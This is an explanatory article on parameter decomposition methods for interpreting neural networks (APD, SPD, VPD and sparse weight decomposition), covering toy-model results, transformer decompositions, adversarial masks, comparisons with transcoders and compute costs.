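The faithfulness term is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. The second term compares the original output with the output when SPD masks every matrix at once. So many random masks make this comparison noisy, so the third term repeats it with one matrix masked at a time. The last term penalises high causal importance, because otherwise SPD could predict 1 for every subcomponent and never remove any.

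SPD needs no simplicity term, because every subcomponent already has rank one and sits in a single layer. Bushnaq and colleagues think this helps explain why SPD avoids shrinkage. Its penalty applies to the predicted importance, not the size of the weights, so even a prediction of 0.95 lets the subcomponent stay at full size.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey suggest three more possible reasons why SPD is easier to tune than APD. First, researchers no longer have to guess how many components an input needs. Second, almost every subcomponent receives a training signal on every input, whereas APD trained only the top $k$ and so had little chance to correct a wrong choice. Third, SPD directly tests the effects of removing subcomponents instead of estimating them from gradients.

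The new design also has drawbacks. Researchers have to group the subcomponents into full components afterwards, and the paper doesn't include an algorithm for this. The small network that predicts a subcomponent's importance uses only that subcomponent's own input, so it may mark the subcomponent as needed even if a later layer doesn't use its output.

### Results on networks that store features

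Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on the same storage networks as APD. The table gives the average length of the recovered columns divided by the true length, so 1 is ideal.

| Network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |

The columns' directions matched the true ones almost perfectly under both methods, with average similarities (MMCS) of 0.998 and 0.996 for APD and 1.000 in both cases for SPD. SPD therefore mainly fixed the shrinkage. It also needed less tuning and gave consistent results across random seeds. When the team gave SPD 20 subcomponents on the five-feature network, five learned the columns and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing, so SPD didn't use the extra subcomponents to split features further.

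A harder test of feature splitting used a network with an identity matrix $I$ in the middle, which passes the two-dimensional activations on unchanged:

$$\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top I W x + b)$$

A transcoder for this middle layer could learn one latent for each of the five features and use one at a time. SPD found only two subcomponents, which added up to $I$ and were needed for almost every input. It found ten in the larger network. APD failed to find the right mechanisms in these networks.

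To see why $I$ doesn't split into five pieces as $W$ does, suppose the five directions have length one and form a regular pentagon. The natural piece for feature $c$ is $w_cw_c^\top$, which passes on only the part of the activations along $w_c$. These five pieces add up to $2.5I$, so each must be scaled by 0.4 for the sum to be faithful. On an input with only feature 1, its piece alone would then pass on 40% of the signal. This supports the argument that faithfulness limits splitting, though only for a very small linear layer.

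### One hundred functions and fifty neurons

The other toy models compute something as well as storing it. The simplest takes 100 sparse inputs $x_i$ between −1 and 1 and is trained to output $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. A fixed random matrix maps the inputs into a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. An input matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the residual stream to an MLP with 50 neurons, and an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the results back. The network seems to compute 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons by using each neuron for several of them.

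APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, spanning both matrices. To test them, the team removed half the components at random. The output usually stayed almost the same if the components for the active inputs were kept, but changed much more if they were removed. Some components also partly computed a second function, so removing them sometimes caused large errors even when the active inputs' own components were kept.

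Like APD, SPD split $W_{\text{in}}$ into 100 subcomponents, one for each input. But it split $W_{\text{out}}$ into 50 subcomponents, and a single active input needed many of them at once. Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that these 50 form one rank-50 component, which carries all the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, and that APD's split of $W_{\text{out}}$ into 100 pieces was a mistake caused by a bad choice of $k$. This is plausible because an input with one active feature would need two components, the one for that feature and the shared $W_{\text{out}}$ component, but $k$ was only 1.28.

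SPD also matched the neurons' actual contributions more closely, which supports the new reading. But when the team set the importance penalty $\beta_3$ too high, SPD produced something close to the old answer, splitting $W_{\text{out}}$ into roughly one subcomponent per input. This time the problem was detectable, because importance values fell far below 1 and the masked network reproduced the output badly.

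The team then spread the 50 neurons over two layers in one model, and 51 neurons over three layers in another, which computed 102 functions. APD had worked on two layers, with more errors than on one, but worked poorly on anything deeper. In both models, SPD found one set of input subcomponents per function, and output subcomponents that always acted together across the layers. Unlike the results for the storage networks, these varied with the random seed. In the two-layer model, the subcomponents' contributions were also slightly too large, and the team didn't understand why. Each subcomponent sits in a single layer, so the researchers themselves joined subcomponents into mechanisms that cross layers, using what they already knew about the model.

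### The toy model had a different trick

In the same month as the SPD paper, Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues (2025) showed in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* that the 50-neuron model did not work as its designers had thought. Stefan Heimersheim, one of the designers, supervised the work.

They started from the simplest strategy, which is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the other half. For an input spread evenly between −1 and 1, ignoring its ReLU gives an average squared error of 1/6, so this strategy averages 1/12, or about 0.083, per active feature. The trained model reached about 0.06, which had looked like evidence that it was computing more than 50 functions.

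The improvement came from the residual stream, whose 100 random directions aren't exactly perpendicular. Each input therefore leaks slightly into the others' outputs, and the MLP can reduce the error by cancelling some of this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues reproduced the effect with a simpler network trained on the target $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + Mx$, where the matrix $M$ represents the leakage. Without $M$, the network did no better than the simple strategy. As $M$ grew, the error at first fell almost linearly.

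Bhagat and colleagues tested whether the mixing only helped the network learn a clever method that would also work without it. They trained a network with the mixing and then continued training on clean targets. The error immediately rose to the level of the simple strategy or above. The neurons' directions also lay mostly in the 50-dimensional space in which $M$ has positive eigenvalues, as expected if $M$ shaped the solution. They still couldn't fully explain how the trained network works.

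Their result makes the test of SPD less informative. The model was supposed to show that parameter decomposition can separate many functions sharing too few neurons, but it probably contains no such computation. Splitting $W_{\text{in}}$ by input also isn't especially hard, because the 100 features have 1,000 dimensions to spread out in. The result doesn't show that SPD decomposed the network wrongly, since SPD's pieces of $W_{\text{in}}$ still match the trained weights.

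### How much a known answer helps

Toy models are useful for catching errors when researchers know the right answer. The shrinkage under APD was obvious because they knew how long the columns should be. But they had been unsure what to expect for $W_{\text{out}}$, and accepted APD's answer and then SPD's. Sharkey told Filan that he hadn't decided whether networks have a true decomposition or only explanations that are shorter than others. He also shared Filan's worry that the toy models tested how networks represent features more than how they carry out computations with several steps. The APD team had built one network by hand to compute four trigonometric functions across two layers, but APD was so hard to train on it that they reported a cherry-picked run.

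Success on toy models also can't show that a language model's mechanisms add up in its parameters in the way both methods require. Braun and colleagues call this an assumption and leave it to experiment. Nor does success on toy models show how to choose the settings for a larger model. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, which announced SPD, reports that the method is still noticeably sensitive to them. To test SPD on networks whose mechanisms aren't known, Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting an identity matrix into a language model and checking whether SPD recovers it as a single component.

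## What happened when the approach was applied to a language model?

The SPD paper covered only toy networks. In November 2025, two independent researchers applied the method to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025). They first had to change how SPD predicts causal importance, because its predictor used only one position in the text at a time. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", it would have to give both uses of "bank" the same importance, although the second probably matters more for the next word. They added a small attention network so that the predicted importance could depend on the rest of the text.

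Their first test was a two-layer model with only attention. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position to determine which position to copy a value from. In each training sequence a special token appeared twice, and the model had to output the token that had followed it the first time. The first layer marks the token that came after the special one, and the second layer finds that token and copies it. SPD recovered this circuit, using one subcomponent in each query, key and value matrix except the second layer's value matrix. It used eleven there, probably because that matrix has to carry the identity of one of 128 tokens. The decomposed model's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, but the first layer's attention patterns matched less well.

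They then decomposed GPT2-small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and removing their directions from the original model made "basketball" much less likely while barely affecting "golf". Removing the direction of one subcomponent for "Woods" had the corresponding effect on "golf". But the subcomponents only had to work on these two sentences, so they reveal little about the rest of GPT2-small.

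In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every attention and MLP matrix in a small language model. Their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), makes two main additions to SPD.

### Masks chosen to do the most damage

SPD's random masks can hide errors because the errors tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 unneeded subcomponents each shift an output, half by +0.01 and half by −0.01. With random masks between 0 and 1, the total shift is typically about 0.03, but it is 0.5 if someone keeps all the positive ones and removes all the negative ones.

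When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without protection against such choices, they could find masks that did far more damage than random ones. VPD therefore searches for harmful masks during training. It uses the same mask formula as SPD, but adjusts the numbers $r_c$ by gradient ascent to make the output as wrong as possible, keeping each between 0 and 1. The subcomponents and the importance predictor are then trained to limit the error these masks cause. VPD also uses random masks, with equal weight, partly to keep training from stalling early.

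The team wanted this search to find flaws that affect many texts rather than exploit harmless noise on a single one. Someone who deletes a model's knowledge of biology, for instance, removes the same subcomponents for every text, and is unlikely to happen to remove the exact combination that disrupts some unrelated sentence. When testing a decomposition, the team therefore has the search use the same values of $r_c$ for a whole batch of texts. During training, the values carry over from batch to batch and change only three times per step.

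### A penalty on frequent use

The other addition deals with subcomponents that do two unrelated jobs. If two mechanisms read different directions $v_A$ and $v_B$ but write to the same direction $u$, their sum is still a rank-one matrix:

$$uv_A^\top + uv_B^\top = u(v_A + v_B)^\top$$

When one subcomponent combines two mechanisms, SPD's training doesn't favor separating them. The merged subcomponent counts once whenever either mechanism is active, so splitting it doesn't lower the total importance. The team saw signs of this in some decompositions, where one subcomponent did one job when its input was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative.

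VPD adds a penalty that grows slightly faster than a subcomponent's use. If $s_c$ is roughly the number of tokens in a batch on which subcomponent $c$ is important, the penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

A merged subcomponent that is important on 200 tokens contributes about 1,530 to this sum. Two separate ones, important on 100 tokens each, contribute about 1,332 together, so the formula favors splitting. The team chose this formula mainly by trial and error.

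VPD also replaces SPD's many tiny importance predictors with one large transformer that takes activations from every layer as input. Its predictions can therefore depend on whether later layers use a subcomponent's output, which wasn't possible with SPD's predictors. The team also fixed an error in SPD, which had allowed slightly negative masks. These caused most of the spurious splitting that SPD showed when the importance penalty was too high.

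### How much of the model the pieces capture

The model has four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embeddings, which the team did not decompose. It was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text and code. VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available for the model's 24 matrices. At the end of the decomposition's training, 9,972 were alive, meaning their average importance was above one in a million, and about 205 had some importance on a typical token.

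The team measured how well the model predicts text when only some of its subcomponents are running. For each result, they found the point in the original model's training when it first predicted text that well. "Pretraining compute recovered" is the share of training completed by that point.

| What runs | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
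| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents under random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The last column shows a larger gap than the losses do. Late in training, a model needs a lot of compute for small gains, so a rise of 0.23 in loss returns it to its performance about an eighth of the way through. The roughly 205 subcomponents that VPD selects for a token therefore explain a much weaker model than the original. By the same measure, an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents recovered about 10% of the training compute when it replaced one layer of GPT-4. VPD does about as well while replacing every layer, but the comparison is rough because one model may have been trained more efficiently than the other.

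### The comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained transcoders on the same model, including cross-layer ones, whose latents can write to several layers. They replaced all four MLPs at once with each method's reconstruction. VPD raised the loss less for a given number of active parts, whether they counted parts per matrix, parts per MLP or total active parameters.

However, VPD is trained to preserve the model's output, while transcoders are normally trained to match activations layer by layer. When the team trained transcoders on the output as well, VPD's clear lead disappeared. They trained some with each layer receiving the original model's activations, and others with activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. The best transcoders beat VPD, but only under the conditions they were trained for. The table gives the rise in loss for per-layer transcoders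 and for VPD.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 at best |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The team concludes that transcoders trained on altered activations learn partly to correct one another's errors, not just to copy what each MLP does. This explanation fits the results well, and it implies that VPD's advantage is more in consistency than in accuracy.

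To compare how easy the parts are to interpret, the team gave a language model several texts that activate a part and one that doesn't, and asked it to identify the one that doesn't. Random guessing succeeds 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the output, as long as the team ignored importance values below 0.1. Ignoring them seems fair, since it barely changes the decomposed model's loss (2.95 instead of 2.94).

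### Does VPD split features?

VPD's masks should rule out the lookup-table trick. To see whether they also prevent feature splitting in practice, the team trained VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 subcomponents were in use, and sparsity and accuracy hardly changed. These counts are lower than 9,972 because they include only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens. Transcoders, by contrast, used nearly all their latents, whether they had 4,000 or 32,000.

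This is the best evidence so far that VPD doesn't split features the way dictionaries do. A follow-up test provides weaker evidence. The team measured the share of parts in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a large one, which would suggest splitting. The share was 57.0% for per-layer transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. But VPD's subcomponents often have no close match even between runs that differ only in their random seed. Across such runs, the best matches for their output directions have an average cosine similarity of 0.48, and the test required more than 0.5. Few subcomponents could therefore have had two matches, whether or not VPD was splitting them.

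Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81 on the same consistency measure. Bushnaq and colleagues aren't sure how much this matters, because a network may have many equally good decompositions. If so, VPD's subcomponents are one of many valid ways to divide the network into mechanisms.

### An attention behaviour, a pronoun and an emoticon

Sharkey had wanted a method that could handle attention heads. The model's second layer has six heads, and one of them puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token. Researchers would usually treat this as that head's function. VPD instead found one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, both important on almost every token, with weights spread over several heads. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect.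 This is good causal evidence that one behaviour can span several heads.

The team also traced how the model completes "The princess lost" with "her". They kept only the subcomponents needed for this prediction and built an attribution graph, using gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences the others. In one pathway, the information that "princess" is female moves to the next position. Another pathway responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns like "her" more likely.

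This case also shows why the search for harmful masks matters. Six subcomponents were enough to predict "her" when the team removed everything else, and they gave it a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 in the full model. But when the search could partly restore the removed subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six leave out much of what the model does, including suppressing other answers. With harmful masks included, the graph had 150 subcomponents, and the search could still lower the probability to 0.443. The team suspects that many published circuits are incomplete in the same way, because researchers have usually looked for small sets of parts without such a test.

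Finally, the team edited the model by hand. They found a subcomponent that responds to the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes to so that it promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The team compared the edit with LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a model by training a small addition to its weights. With 10 training examples, LoRA disturbed nearby text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed text in general more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less than the hand edit did.

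Goodfire's *Paper Summary* acknowledges this gap but presents the edit as proof that VPD "identifies real computational machinery within models". One example, which the paper calls cherry-picked, is not enough to support that claim. The team chose emoticons because the model had a few subcomponents that seemed to handle only them.

### Where the decomposition breaks

The decomposition withstands a short search for harmful masks but not a long one. The table shows how far the model's predictions move from those of the original model as the search takes more steps.

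| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

So removing some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents wrecks the model. Some of this may be harmless noise, and the team doesn't aim for complete robustness, but they expect that a better search during training could achieve much more of it. They also don't know whether the current level of robustness is enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an account of the whole model.

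The attribution graphs don't explain the functions that connect subcomponents. They reduce each interaction to a single number for a single prompt, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Like APD's attributions, the numbers can be too low when an attention head puts nearly all its attention on one position. In the MLPs, the unexplained functions could involve thousands of neurons. Early measurements, which the team calls crude, suggest that most subcomponents there interact with only a few others.

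How to measure simplicity is also unsettled. VPD looks for short descriptions of the parameters the model uses on each input, but researchers want short descriptions of the computation, and the two can differ. Low rank and infrequent use are only stand-ins for a simple computation. The team added an algorithm for grouping subcomponents into full components, which SPD lacked, but it only detects subcomponents that are active at the same position, so it can miss circuits that move information between positions.

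One reader objected that the method seems to depend on each component mattering for only a few tokens, while the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those behind a model's attempts to deceive people, might be active much more often. One of the authors replied that VPD can find components in constant use, such as the pair that attends to the previous token. He conceded that it would struggle to separate many circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. If the model used them any less often, he argued, separating them should lower the training loss, so the difficulty would be getting the training to work. His answer is reasonable in theory, but nobody has yet shown VPD separating several circuits that are nearly always active.

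### Cost and larger models

The model has only 67 million parameters, tiny by 2026 standards, but decomposing it took a lot of compute. Going by the dimensions in the paper, the network that predicts causal importance has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model. It was trained on about 13 billion tokens, compared with the model's 52 billion. Training compute grows roughly with parameters times tokens, so the predictor alone probably took about twice as much compute as the original model. In 2022 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had worried that decomposing a model might take more compute than training it, and at this scale it apparently did.

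One response is to decompose only the part of a model that handles a chosen kind of text. Christensen and Smith did this using activations from a couple of sentences. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey pointed out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that these activations cover only a small part of the space, so what the subcomponents do elsewhere is arbitrary, and removing them can disrupt unrelated text.

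They solve this by also training on ordinary text and giving each matrix a catch-all component for everything else. On the chosen text, a search removes the catch-all in the most harmful amounts, so the subcomponents must reproduce the model's behavior without it. The catch-all stays in place on other text.

They tried this on CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using the model that VPD had decomposed. The method used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and found 1,638 subcomponents. A model made only of these behaved much like the original on CSS but broke down on every other language they tested.

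Vigouroux and Sharkey also studied a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside the embeddings. They targeted two lines that are very common in Python code, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Removing a few subcomponents erased either completion with almost no effect on other text. They then swapped the output directions of matching subcomponents, and the model wrote "pd" after numpy and "np" after pandas. The swap worked on both pairs of subcomponents they tried, and it is a stricter test than removal because the training never optimises for swaps. But short memorised phrases are easy targets, and the method may miss backup mechanisms that aren't needed while the main ones are working.

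Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied a simpler method to a much larger model in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. Sparse weight decomposition (SWD) approximates a weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, $W \approx AB$. Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a rank-one piece with few connections. SWD takes little compute because it has no network to predict which pieces an input needs and doesn't train the pieces to be removable in any combination. It matched the accuracy of trained replacements such as transcoders with less than 1% of their data.

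When Yan and colleagues ran VPD on a single matrix of GPT2-small, its accuracy plateaued below that of the other methods, so they left it out of their comparison of circuits. In its place they used a version of VPD trained to match the matrix's own output, and SWD needed far fewer connections than that version to reproduce the same behaviour. This result was likely, since SWD, unlike VPD, is designed to have few connections. VPD's lower accuracy is more worrying, although VPD was built for training on a whole model rather than a single matrix.

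SWD also worked on Qwen3.5-27B, which has about 400 times as many parameters as the model VPD decomposed, but the group replaced only one of its MLP matrices. They replaced every attention and MLP matrix only in GPT2-small. With these replacements, the model's loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they fine-tuned the nonzero values to predict text. But fine-tuning changes what the weights compute, so the improved version is no longer strictly a decomposition of the original model.
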